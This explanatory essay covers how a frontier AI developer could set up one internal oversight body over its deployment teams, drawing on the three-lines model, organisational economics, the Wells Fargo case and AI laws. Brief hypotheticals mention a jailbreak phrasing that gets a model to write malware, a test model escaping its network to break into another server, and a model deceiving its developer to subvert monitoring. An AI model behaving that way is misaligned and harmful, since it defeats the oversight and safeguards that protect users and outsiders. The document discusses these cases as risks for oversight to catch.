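# One internal oversight body for all of an AI developer's deployment teams

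## What the oversight body is and whom it watches

An internal oversight body is a single function inside a frontier AI developer whose remit covers all of the company's deployment teams. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced existing models. A deployment team is any team in the company that puts such a model to use, even if it only runs the model in test environments. Several teams usually do this at once. One runs a chat app for the public, another sells access to software companies, and another lets the company's own researchers work with the model.

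"Central oversight" can mean a team that monitors how people use the model and blocks misuse, a team that objects to launches, or auditors who tell the board of directors whether anyone is doing those two jobs properly. A company can give one body several of these jobs, but some combinations undermine the oversight.

### One model, six teams

Imagine a developer with one main model and six deployment teams. The company is invented and its arrangements are simplified.

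| Deployment team | Who uses the model | Safeguards around it | What the team can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The public | Filters on questions and answers; account bans | Conversations, for a limited time |
| API (an interface through which other firms build the model into their products) | Software firms and their customers | A usage policy; lighter filters | The firm's account, seldom the person behind a request |
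| Coding agents | Programmers, on whose machines the model runs commands | A permission prompt before risky commands | Commands run and files changed |
| Business and government contracts | Named organisations | Terms that differ from contract to contract | Sometimes nothing, if the customer hosts the model |
| Internal research use | The developer's own staff, often before release | Staff access rules; few filters | Logs that the researchers themselves manage |
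| Test environments | Evaluators and automated tests | A sealed-off network; filters off on purpose, to measure what the model can do | Test transcripts |

The trained model is the same in every row, but there are six different answers to whether it is safe to use. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues more generally that a frontier model's harmfulness often depends heavily on context, not only on the model itself.

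Suppose the consumer app team discovers a phrasing that gets the model to write working malware, and adds a rule to its filter the same afternoon. The phrasing still works on the API, which does not use that filter. The consequences are worse with the coding agents, because the model can execute what it writes. The contracts team cannot tell whether a customer has tried the phrasing in its own data centre, and the researchers have no filter to update. No team has been careless, but the new rule protects only one of the six routes.

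*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains that such gaps arise when nobody is responsible for a risk, or when two teams each assume that the other is dealing with it. Schuett concedes that there seems to be no public data on how many real incidents these gaps cause. The case for watching all six teams together therefore rests more on plausibility than on a record of harm.

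An oversight body that watched only products would start too late. Staff and testers get the model first and with the fewest filters, and thieves might steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) before the company has released anything. The remit should therefore include internal research and test environments, which are the easiest to leave out because they involve no customers.

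### The Three Lines Model

The usual scheme for dividing up this work comes from corporate governance, and financial firms were early users. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a short history by the risk-software vendor Protecht, cites a 2003 paper in which the UK's Financial Services Authority noted that many firms already used "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, issued its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. By 2015, according to a survey that Schuett cites, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, he found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs did.

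The model starts with the board of directors, which answers to outsiders for how the company is run. The board decides how much risk the company will accept and delegates the work to management.

The first line delivers the product and is responsible for managing its risks. For example, a safety engineer on the coding agents team might write the rule for when the agent must stop and ask permission. She is part of the first line, whatever her job title, because she designs and operates a control on her own team's product.

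The second line helps the first line manage risk, and also monitors and challenges it. At the example developer, the second line is a central risk team, which writes the standard all six deployment teams use to test their safeguards. When the coding agents team wants to drop the permission prompt for some class of commands, the risk team asks what evidence supports the change, and says so if the evidence is weak.

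The third line is internal audit. Some months later, an internal auditor pulls the records of that decision to check whether the engineer ran the tests the standard calls for and whether the risk team's objection changed anything or was only filed. The auditor's superior, the chief audit executive, takes the findings to a committee of the board. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer reports how much risk there is, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report. The board needs this because its part-time members otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell them. Outside auditors and regulators add a further check.

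The lines are roles, and the IIA says they need not match the organisation chart. One team, or even one person, may have both first-line and second-line roles. Schuett, for example, places lawyers in the second line when they only advise and in the first when they are responsible for compliance. He is wary of giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because in practice they rarely regard risk management as their responsibility. His concern matters at an AI developer, where the technical safety team is the obvious place to put a new oversight job.

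The boundary between the second and third lines is much firmer. Second-line staff support and challenge management's decisions, so in the IIA's view they are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to. There may be good reasons for the example developer to have its central risk team report straight to the board, but the team would still be second line. Bringing the six teams under one body does not make their oversight independent.

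The IIA replaced its 2020 paper with a new statement on 8 July 2026. Protecht finds no material change in the model, and the roles described above remain in the new definitions.

### Two meanings of "internal audit"

Schuett explains that in corporate governance, "internal audit" is a technical term for a function that evaluates whether a company's risk management, control and governance processes work, is independent of senior management, and reports to the board. Elsewhere, people use the term more loosely for any audit that a company's own staff carry out. He gives the example of Raji and colleagues (2020), who call an audit internal if the auditor belongs to the organisation being audited.

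In the loose sense, an internal audit might examine a model, an application or a governance structure, and nobody has to report the result to the board. What counts as "internal" can also vary. Schuett mentions a proposal to classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company. Under that proposal, METR, an outside research organisation that has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would count as an internal auditor.

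At the example developer, the consumer app team might spend a week attacking its own app before a launch. This is an internal audit in the loose sense, and probably a useful one, but in the strict sense it is first-line testing. A developer that announces "we audit our models internally" may mean either this kind of testing or the work of a function that reports to its board. Here, internal audit always has the strict sense, and assurance is the internal audit function's evidence-backed statement that controls work as intended.

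### Monitoring, challenge and audit

With the roles in place, it is possible to say what a single oversight body might be asked to do.

The oversight body might run the monitors, which is continuous operational work. Software screens sessions on the API or in the coding agents, people review what it flags, and someone suspends accounts. The IIA lists "monitoring" among second-line roles, but it uses the word to mean checking how well others manage risk. Operating a misuse filter is closer to first-line work, because the filter is itself a control. A central team that runs the filters for all six deployment teams has taken over part of their job.

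The oversight body might challenge release decisions. This work happens mainly at release gates, where a model or product may not proceed without a recorded decision. The body reads the test results, questions them and records whether it agrees or objects.

The body might instead audit both, checking afterward whether the monitors find what they should and whether the challenge has any effect. Because audits are periodic and rely on samples, they cannot replace the monitors, just as a yearly bank inspection cannot replace the controls on each transaction.

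Combining the monitoring with the audit is where the trouble starts. Suppose the body runs a monitor over the coding agents. In one month the monitor screens a million sessions and flags 500, and reviewers confirm real misuse in 400 of them. Four flags in five were right, which looks good, but the figure gives no information about the misuse that the monitor missed. To learn that, somebody has to draw a sample from the 999,500 unflagged sessions and read it. If a sample of 2,000 turns up four cases, the rate is 0.2%, or about 2,000 missed cases over the month. The monitor then caught roughly 400 out of 2,400, one in six. (Four cases make for a rough estimate; anything from about 500 to 5,000 missed cases would fit.)

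If the body that runs the monitor also does this check, it decides whether to draw the sample, which sessions to include, whether a doubtful case counts as misuse, and when to report the result to the board. Each choice affects how good its own monitor looks. Even honest reviewers will tend to miss the same sessions as the monitor if they share its builders' idea of misuse.

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 model, internal auditors do not give assurance on any activity for which they are, or recently were, responsible, and a board that wants assurance on that activity must get it from a qualified third party. Likewise, an auditor who signed off a launch cannot later assess that decision independently. One body can more easily combine running monitors with challenging releases, since both are management tasks, but it then has some interest in believing that its monitors make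 a launch safe.

Not everyone thinks shared duties are so harmful. The IIA's 2026 statement allows a chief audit executive to take on second-line responsibilities if appropriate safeguards are in place. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to audit's independence in duties shared between the second and third lines, though they were judging their own professions. Protecht doubts that safeguards resolve every practical concern about self-review. For the missed sessions in the example, it is hard to see which safeguard could replace a second reviewer.

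### Critics of the three lines

The model has performed poorly in some famous cases. In *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) trace banking failures to four weaknesses, each with an obvious counterpart at an AI developer.

First-line staff are paid to generate revenue, so control comes second. At the Swiss bank UBS, top management received only understated reports of a growing exposure to American mortgages. Second-line staff work beside the risk-takers every day and may come to share their views. They may also lack the skill or seniority to argue. At Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Control departments opened several inquiries into irregularities in his trades, but nobody challenged his untruthful answers forcefully enough. A risk team that cannot follow an engineer's explanation of a strange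 log would be in much the same position. Auditors may look in the wrong place or report too late. UBS's auditors found control weaknesses at the critical trading desk but took months to finalise their report.

Arndorfer and Minto propose adding external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line of defense. This suits banks, which supervisors already oversee routinely. Leech and Hanlon (2016) set out a model with five lines. In *Rethinking the Traditional “Three Lines of Defense” Risk Management Model*, Leech makes the board the last of the five, responsible for making sure the other four manage risk effectively.

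Another complaint is that the model is vague. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, a commentary on the 2026 revision, Marks argues that the second line is now so broad that information security, finance and much else fit both there and in the first line. He asks which board or senior management decision the model would change. The misuse filters discussed above support his argument.

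The usual reply, which Schuett takes from Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), is that the three lines remain "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed". Extra lines would add complexity, and the rival models have far fewer users. This is a fair reason to borrow the model's vocabulary, but weak evidence that the model reduces risk. Schuett acknowledges that he found no high-quality study of whether it does. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better but still thin. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had no audit.

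The model helps describe who does what and identify when one body holds two jobs that should be separate. Whether the arrangement works depends on details the model leaves open.

### What the designer has to settle

For the developer with six deployment teams, the following questions cover those details. The order matters somewhat because the early answers limit the later ones.

1. Which tasks should move from the six teams to the oversight body, and which should stay with the people who know the product?
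2. What do the law and the company's public pledges already require, whatever the designer would prefer?
3. What may the body do on its own authority, such as open any log or hold a release, and to whom does its head report?
4. How does a finding in the consumer app reach the body, the other five teams and the board, and how fast?
5. What should auditors test in each team, how often, and on what evidence?
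6. How might the body come to serve the interests of the teams it watches, a state known as capture, and what would prevent it?
7. Who checks the body's own work?
8. How do the arrangements that developers have now measure up, and how far should a developer centralise at all?

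## Deciding which tasks to centralise

A developer can centralise any one of information, decisions and staff without the others. The six teams might log every incident in one central register while each still decides when to launch. Safety staff might work within the teams but report to the oversight body. Most arguments for centralising apply to one of these and have little bearing on the others.

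### Patterns that no single team can see

Suppose each of the six deployment teams averages one serious incident every two months. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. A team then has no incidents in 61% of months, one in 30%, two in 8%, and three or more in 1.4%.

The developer wants an alarm that rings when something has changed. It could give each of its six teams an alarm that rings at three incidents in a month. When nothing is wrong, at least one of the six would still ring in about 8% of months (1 − 0.986⁶). Alternatively, the oversight body could count all six teams' incidents together, which average three a month in total, and set one alarm to ring at six. That alarm would also ring falsely in about 8% of months, so the comparison is fair.

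| What has happened | At least one local alarm rings | Pooled alarm rings | Either rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| A shared fault triples every team's rate, to 1.5 | 72% | 88% | 90% |
| One team's rate rises to 3, the rest stay at 0.5 | 61% | 47% | 66% |

A shared fault might be a model update that makes the model easier to talk out of its refusals. Each team sees only a small rise, which could easily be chance, but the rise is clearer when all six teams' figures are combined. The local alarms are less useful than their 72% detection rate suggests. In 40% of months exactly one of them rings, and that team will naturally look for the fault in its own product. Two or more ring in only 32% of months.

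When only one team has a problem, the pooled alarm does worse because normal variation in the other five teams hides the change. The total rises only from 3 to 5.5, which is still below the threshold. Each kind of alarm catches problems the other misses, so the developer should run both. Some of the extra detection in the last column comes simply from alarms going off more often, which also produces a false alarm in about one month in eight.

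The example works only if every team means the same thing by "incident". If the consumer app team records every complaint and the researchers record only break-ins, the total is meaningless. A team with far more incidents than the rest would also dominate the sum. The pooled alarm requires very little authority, though. The centre needs six numbers a month and someone assigned to add them up, but no veto over any team's launch.

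### One standard, few specialists

A common definition of an incident is the simplest example of a common standard. Common standards are also useful because, as with the malware phrasing, the weakest safeguard partly determines the protection for all products. The objection is that the products differ. A permission prompt makes sense when a coding agent is about to delete files, but very little sense in a chat window. A central standard can accommodate these differences if it specifies what evidence each team must produce and lets the team choose the safeguard.

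Specialists are hard to divide among teams. For example, few people can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a biological weapon, so six teams are unlikely to find one each. Pooling these specialists also saves time, even though delay is a common complaint about central review.

Suppose six teams each have their own reviewer, a review takes two working days on average, and requests keep each reviewer busy 90% of the time. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average turnaround of 20 days, nearly all of it waiting. If the six reviewers instead form one pool, where whoever is free takes the next request, the average turnaround falls to about four and a half days.

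But this gain is easily lost. If the pooled reviewers know the products less well, and each review takes just a quarter of a day longer as a result, requests arrive slightly faster than six people can handle them and the backlog grows without limit. A company that uses pooling to cut staff will get the same result. The delays people complain about therefore come from understaffing and lost local knowledge.

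The remaining argument for centralising safety work is that it distances the people doing it from pressure to launch. A safety engineer whose bonus and promotion depend on a launch has an incentive to judge the test results good enough. Moving her to the central body removes some of that pressure, but not all of it if the head of that body reports to an executive who wants the same launch. The move also takes her away from the people who know what the product does.

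### When coordination needs a headquarters

That trade-off has a formal treatment. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, imagine a company with two divisions. Each division has an ideal decision, θ, which depends on local conditions and which only its own manager knows. Division 1 loses profit when its actual decision, d₁, departs from its ideal, and also when it departs from the other division's decision, d₂:

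profit₁ = −(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The number δ measures how much it matters that the two decisions match. Each manager gives weight λ to his own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. λ ranges from ½, where a manager weighs both equally, to 1, where he cares only about his own. Headquarters cares about both divisions equally, but it knows only what the managers tell it and cannot check what they say.

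Managers therefore exaggerate. The head of the coding agents team, for example, wants a slightly looser rule than the company norm but asks for a much looser one, expecting headquarters to split the difference. When decisions need to match more closely, headquarters gives less weight to local conditions, so managers exaggerate more and headquarters learns less from them. If two managers settle things directly, a greater need to match makes them exaggerate less, because a mismatch would hurt them both and so each listens more carefully to the other.

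Managers still tell headquarters more of the truth than they tell each other, but this advantage of centralising shrinks as coordination becomes more important. The main result is therefore that leaving decisions with the managers is better whenever λ is above ½ but below 17/28, however much coordination matters. At 17/28, a manager values his own division about one and a half times as much as the other. This result goes against the intuition that anything needing coordination needs a headquarters. Local decisions are also better whenever δ is small enough, however selfish the managers are. Centralising is better only if coordination matters a good deal and the managers are sufficiently biased towards their own divisions.

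Putting numbers into Alonso and colleagues' formulas gives an idea of the stakes. A loss of 1 is what the company would suffer if it ignored local conditions and fixed both decisions at the average.

| Manager's weight on own division (λ) | Need to match (δ) | Loss if managers decide | Loss if headquarters decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.420 | 0.421 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.166 |

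When managers only slightly favour their own division, centralising decisions and leaving them to the divisions work almost equally well. The choice matters more when managers care only about their own division, and the better arrangement then depends on how much their decisions affect each other.

At the example developer, how often a coding agent should stop and ask permission barely affects the other five teams, so the decision can stay with the team that has the relevant knowledge. The rule against the malware phrasing should be centralised, because every route needs it and a team whose bonuses depend on its own growth will be tempted to claim an exemption.

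A developer can also choose a middle way between centralising a task and leaving it to each team. In 1923 Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, set up a committee where engineers from the car divisions exchanged ideas while the division managers kept full control. The six teams could do something similar with their safeguards. Rewarding team heads for the safety of the whole company would also weaken the case for a headquarters, though they would put somewhat less effort into their own products.

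Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from it here. Headquarters maximises the company's profit, so harm to outsiders counts only if it costs the company money. The exaggeration problem also arises because headquarters knows only what managers tell it. An oversight body that can open the logs itself is in a better position. Schuett passes on a warning that, without such access, the second line may not even realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

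### The right to decide and the power to decide

An oversight body with the final say on every launch may actually decide few of them if the deployment teams know more about the launches than it does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with the right to decide but too little information will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes.

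In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior finds out the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and finding out takes effort. If the superior knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts, because picking blindly could be worse. His favourite is worth a fraction α of B to her on average, so α measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is:

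E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort

An oversight body can gain more real control by reviewing fewer launches. Suppose it has the staff to study one launch in ten properly (E = 0.1), while the teams know the facts about four in five (e = 0.8). The body then decides 10% of launches on its own judgement. In another 72% (0.9 × 0.8), it formally approves the launch but follows the team's recommendation. In the remaining 18%, nobody knows enough, and in the model nothing goes ahead. If the body gave up the minor launches and could study half of the rest, it would rely on the team's recommendation for only 40% of those it still reviewed.

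Urgency, like overload, causes rubber-stamping. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they first get involved once it is finished. An oversight body that first hears of a product in launch week is in the same position.

The formula also quantifies the worry that teams will stop taking responsibility for their risks. The subordinate's investigation affects the outcome only in the share of cases, 1 − E, where the superior has not found out the facts herself. If the centre could study 80% of launches, a team's own investigation would matter in only 20%, and the team would do less of it. Giving the team the right to decide restores its incentive to investigate, but the centre loses control. A developer can reduce this trade-off by having the centre review a launch only after the team submits test results. The centre then judges and spot-checks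 the team's work without replacing it.

The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, good for the superior, which is why she approves it even when uninformed. That assumption can fail for a launch that might do serious harm, and an overseer who does not know the facts should then refuse. This is a good reason for a release gate that blocks any launch the overseer has not explicitly approved.

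Authority can also affect what a subordinate reports. Aghion and Tirole find that he may tell a powerful superior less when their interests differ sharply, for fear that she will use the information to overrule him. If their interests are close enough, her authority may encourage him to tell her more. Teams could therefore be less candid with an oversight body that has a veto, which is another reason for it to have its own access to the records.

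### One point of failure

If all six teams rely on one central filter, a phrasing that gets past it will work against every team. But a shared filter would also have spread the consumer app team's malware fix to the other teams within the hour. It makes sense to centralise the fix and keep some variety in the defences, for example by leaving the coding agents their permission prompt whatever the filter does. Common standards and a common incident register are less risky to centralise, since a mistake in them does not by itself let an attack through.

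A central team can be a single point of failure. It may become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) concedes in an account of the Preparedness team that OpenAI disputes. Splitting the work among the deployment teams puts analysis next to engineering, but may leave no team with the whole picture. Making each deployment team responsible for acting on warnings, and having the central body record whether it did, meets most of both objections.

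### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, used the decentralised arrangement for years. Its retail arm, the Community Bank, set sales goals that its own leaders expected only half the regions to meet. Under that pressure, some employees opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, and its directors first learned that total from settlements with the authorities in September 2016. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of the inquiry that followed, which four independent directors oversaw and for which a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

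The bank's motto for its divisions was "run it like you own it", and each division had its own risk and personnel staff. The Community Bank's risk officer answered to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a secondary reporting line to the central risk organisation. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not order a division to change anything. Management believed that risks arose in the divisions and that people there managed them best, and it partly credited this approach for the bank getting through the 2008 financial crisis fairly safely. Even the consultants who reviewed the risk organisation in 2013 did not recommend centralisation, though they did recommend stronger central oversight.

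The centre had trouble getting information. In 2012 a regional head told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic. Loughlin asked the Community Bank to explain the goals to the management risk committee, and got a presentation with a lot of jargon and few figures. Tolstedt told the regional head to stop talking to Loughlin. Loughlin didn't hear until April 2014 that the division had dismissed about 1,000 people for sales violations in the previous year.

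The board was also poorly informed. In May 2015 its risk committee asked for the division's total and was told of 230 dismissals. The head of internal investigations had counted 1,293 dismissals and resignations for 2014 alone. A draft of the presentation had put the total at about 1% of employees, but the people preparing it deleted that figure, most likely because the Community Bank's risk officer called it unreliable.

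Some people at the centre did have the numbers, which complicates the case for centralising. The chief operational risk officer knew of roughly 1,000 dismissals a year and thought this was low for such a large division. The corporate head of personnel received a table in February 2013 showing 935 dismissals and resignations for 2011 and 1,142 for 2012, and later did not recall reading it in detail. The personnel systems contained plenty of information, but nobody had put it together, and lawyers dealt with cases one at a time.

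In 2004, the bank's internal investigators, who appear to have worked independently of the divisions, reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The report reached the chief auditor and a senior lawyer, among others, but the directors found no evidence that it went further, and the bank did not drop the goals until twelve years later.

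After the scandal, the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the divisions' chain of command to the central risk organisation in 2016, and it planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Personnel heads in the divisions began to report to the corporate personnel department. A new office combined ethics, internal investigations and the oversight of sales practices and complaints. The directors concluded that the bank should have centralised risk management earlier, and that events had shown that a strong central function was the best way to manage risk.

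That verdict is stronger than the evidence. The directors were judging a company they had overseen themselves, and blaming the structure is comfortable for a board. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the report largely ignored the board's central part in the scandal, though the report does list three things the board could have done better. The directors also named the sales goals, not the structure, as the root cause.

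The timing does not support their case for centralising either. The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It began to recover in 2013, when the bank started to moderate its goals and watch sales more closely, and had passed 95% by 2016, the year the risk staff moved. The report also came out too soon to show whether the new structure worked.

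The case supports a narrower conclusion, that a risk officer whose career depends on the head of a division cannot be relied on to report bad news about it. Having the officer in this case report to someone else would have given the centre better information, but would not have led anyone there to see 1,000 dismissals a year as a warning.

### Staff who sit with the team and report to the centre

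As part of its remedy, the bank left risk officers in the divisions but changed whom they answered to. An AI developer can do the same. An embedded safety engineer would sit with the coding agents team, attend its design meetings and read its logs, while a manager at the centre set her tasks, pay and promotion. She would hear about a planned change weeks before launch, early enough for someone to study it, and the centre would no longer depend on the team head's account.

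This answers the complaint about lost local knowledge better than any rule about reports, but it has drawbacks. Six teams need at least six such people, unless the small teams share one. A team that dislikes her can hold its real meetings without her, as Tolstedt's conduct suggests, so she needs access that does not depend on an invitation. If the team likes her, she may gradually adopt its view of what is safe. She should also not run the filters she tests.

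### Where each task should go

The oversight body should have nearly all of the deployment teams' information, because sharing it takes little effort and is useful. Centralising decisions is more burdensome, but it is worthwhile when one team's choice affects the others and that team has reasons to favour itself. The teams can keep all other tasks, since they know their products.

Logs are a partial exception to central storage because they are bulky and contain private conversations, and some contracts forbid the developer to copy them. The teams can keep their own logs, provided that the centre can read whatever the developer may lawfully read and doesn't have to ask the team first. The centre should hold its own copy of the researchers' logs, because the people who appear in those logs also manage them.

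The oversight body and the deployment teams should divide release decisions according to how serious the consequences could be. If the oversight body has to approve every change to every product, it will end up approving most of them without reading them.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The centre writes them; teams may ask for recorded exceptions | Counts and test results must mean the same thing everywhere |
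| Logs | The team keeps them in a common format; the centre has direct read access and its own copy of the researchers' logs | Copying everything is costly and sometimes unlawful, but the centre should not rely on the team's account |
| Incident records | The centre keeps one register; each team files its incidents and keeps its own alarm | Pooled and local alarms catch different faults |
| Testing | The team tests during development; embedded staff run the tests that count towards release; central specialists handle rare hazards | Testers need to know the product without depending on its launch |
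| Release decisions | The team decides changes whose effects stay within its product; the centre decides on new models, weaker safeguards and changes that affect other teams | The centre can study only a few decisions well |
| Audit | Internal audit, a central function separate from everyone else in this table | Nobody can give independent assurance on their own work |

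## What laws and public pledges require

Keeping internal audit separate from the teams it checks is good practice, but legal requirements for oversight vary. European rules are the most specific about who should do what. California mostly requires developers to follow the arrangements they write down for themselves. In September 2026, six American companies signed a pledge at the White House that describes a structure much like the three lines, but it has no legal force.

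### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a company may show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

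Commitment 8 of the code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A signatory that adopts the allocation in the middle column, as far as its risks require, is presumed to have complied.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the code | At the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | The board's risk committee |
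| Ownership | The executives who run research and product development, with operational managers under them | The heads of research and product, and the six team leads |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or product development | The chief risk officer, who runs the central risk team |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" and outside help as appropriate | The chief audit executive |

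The strictest rule here keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product development. It would not have helped much at Wells Fargo, because the chief risk officer there already had no sales business to run and the rule doesn't cover whom the divisions' risk staff report to. Another measure under Commitment 8 is more relevant to his problem, because it requires management to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

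The code is less strict about internal audit. It lists internal assurance providers among the levels of the organisation only "if available", so a developer without an internal audit function could argue that another arrangement serves the same purpose.

Its coverage is wide, though. The glossary defines "use" to include the developer's own use of a model, and "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards, so the researchers' unfiltered version and the one in the test environments both count. A developer must also keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk. It does not have to store them in one place as long as it can compile them when the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, asks, so the six teams could lawfully keep six sets of records.

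### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

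Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework has to cover the company's internal governance practices, how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's own oversight.

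The act doesn't prescribe what those practices should be. Instead, the state collects evidence and checks what the companies claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes quickly, the companies have most of the expertise, and rules written too early could lock in measures that don't work.

A developer breaks the law if it ignores a launch veto that its own framework gives its oversight body, but the law doesn't require the framework to include a veto. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a launch date. Even so, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise little in its framework.

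Once the developer writes one of the oversight body's powers into its framework, that power is harder to remove quietly, because the developer has to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. A board could use this requirement to help the body survive a commercial emergency.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Because the developer must report on internal use, someone has to assess the internal research team, and it should be someone outside that team.

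The company must also give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and violations. Whoever makes a report gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in a report. Wells Fargo's directors had no such guarantee of hearing bad news. The company has to offer the channel only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes an embedded safety engineer but probably not a designer on the consumer app who finds the same problem, though California's general whistleblower law still protects the designer. Companies should open the channel to everyone, which is easy to do, because many people outside safety teams see the logs.

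### When the reporting clock starts

The European code and SB 53 both set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, which is relevant to the case for a central register. Under the code, a signatory has 2 days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. SB 53 allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

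Suppose a model in one of the example developer's test environments escapes its sealed-off network and breaks into another company's server, but nobody is hurt. Under the European code, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days. California's SB 53 may not require a report. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

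Six teams that each classify their own incidents will get some of these distinctions wrong. The deadlines also run from when the company becomes aware of or discovers an incident, and neither text mentions when the right department hears about it. If a test engineer notices the break-in on Monday and the lawyers learn of it a week later, the company may already have missed the European deadline.

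### New York and Illinois

Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her office said when she signed it that large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents, much as in California, with a 72-hour deadline for reports in New York. The law also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

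Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028, while SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. Annual independent audits change the internal body's job even if the law doesn't change its structure. The auditors will want to see how each of the six teams reached its decisions, and a developer that starts keeping those records in 2028 will have little to show them.

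### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company commits to have:

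- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work;
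- an independent committee of the board to oversee all this, receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed.

Under the last commitment, the committee is to hear from "the teams operating the controls" and from auditors and evaluators, whether they work inside or outside the company. The natural reading is that different people run the controls and check them, and that each group can reach the board separately, but the text does not forbid an overlap between the groups.

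The internal team's second task, ensuring that problems get fixed, can conflict with its first. The team may end up fixing the problems itself and later have to check its own repairs. It is safer for the deployment team to make the repairs and the internal team to test them.

Critics have focused on enforcement. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies may choose and pay their own auditors and need not publish the results. The Accord does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common testing method.

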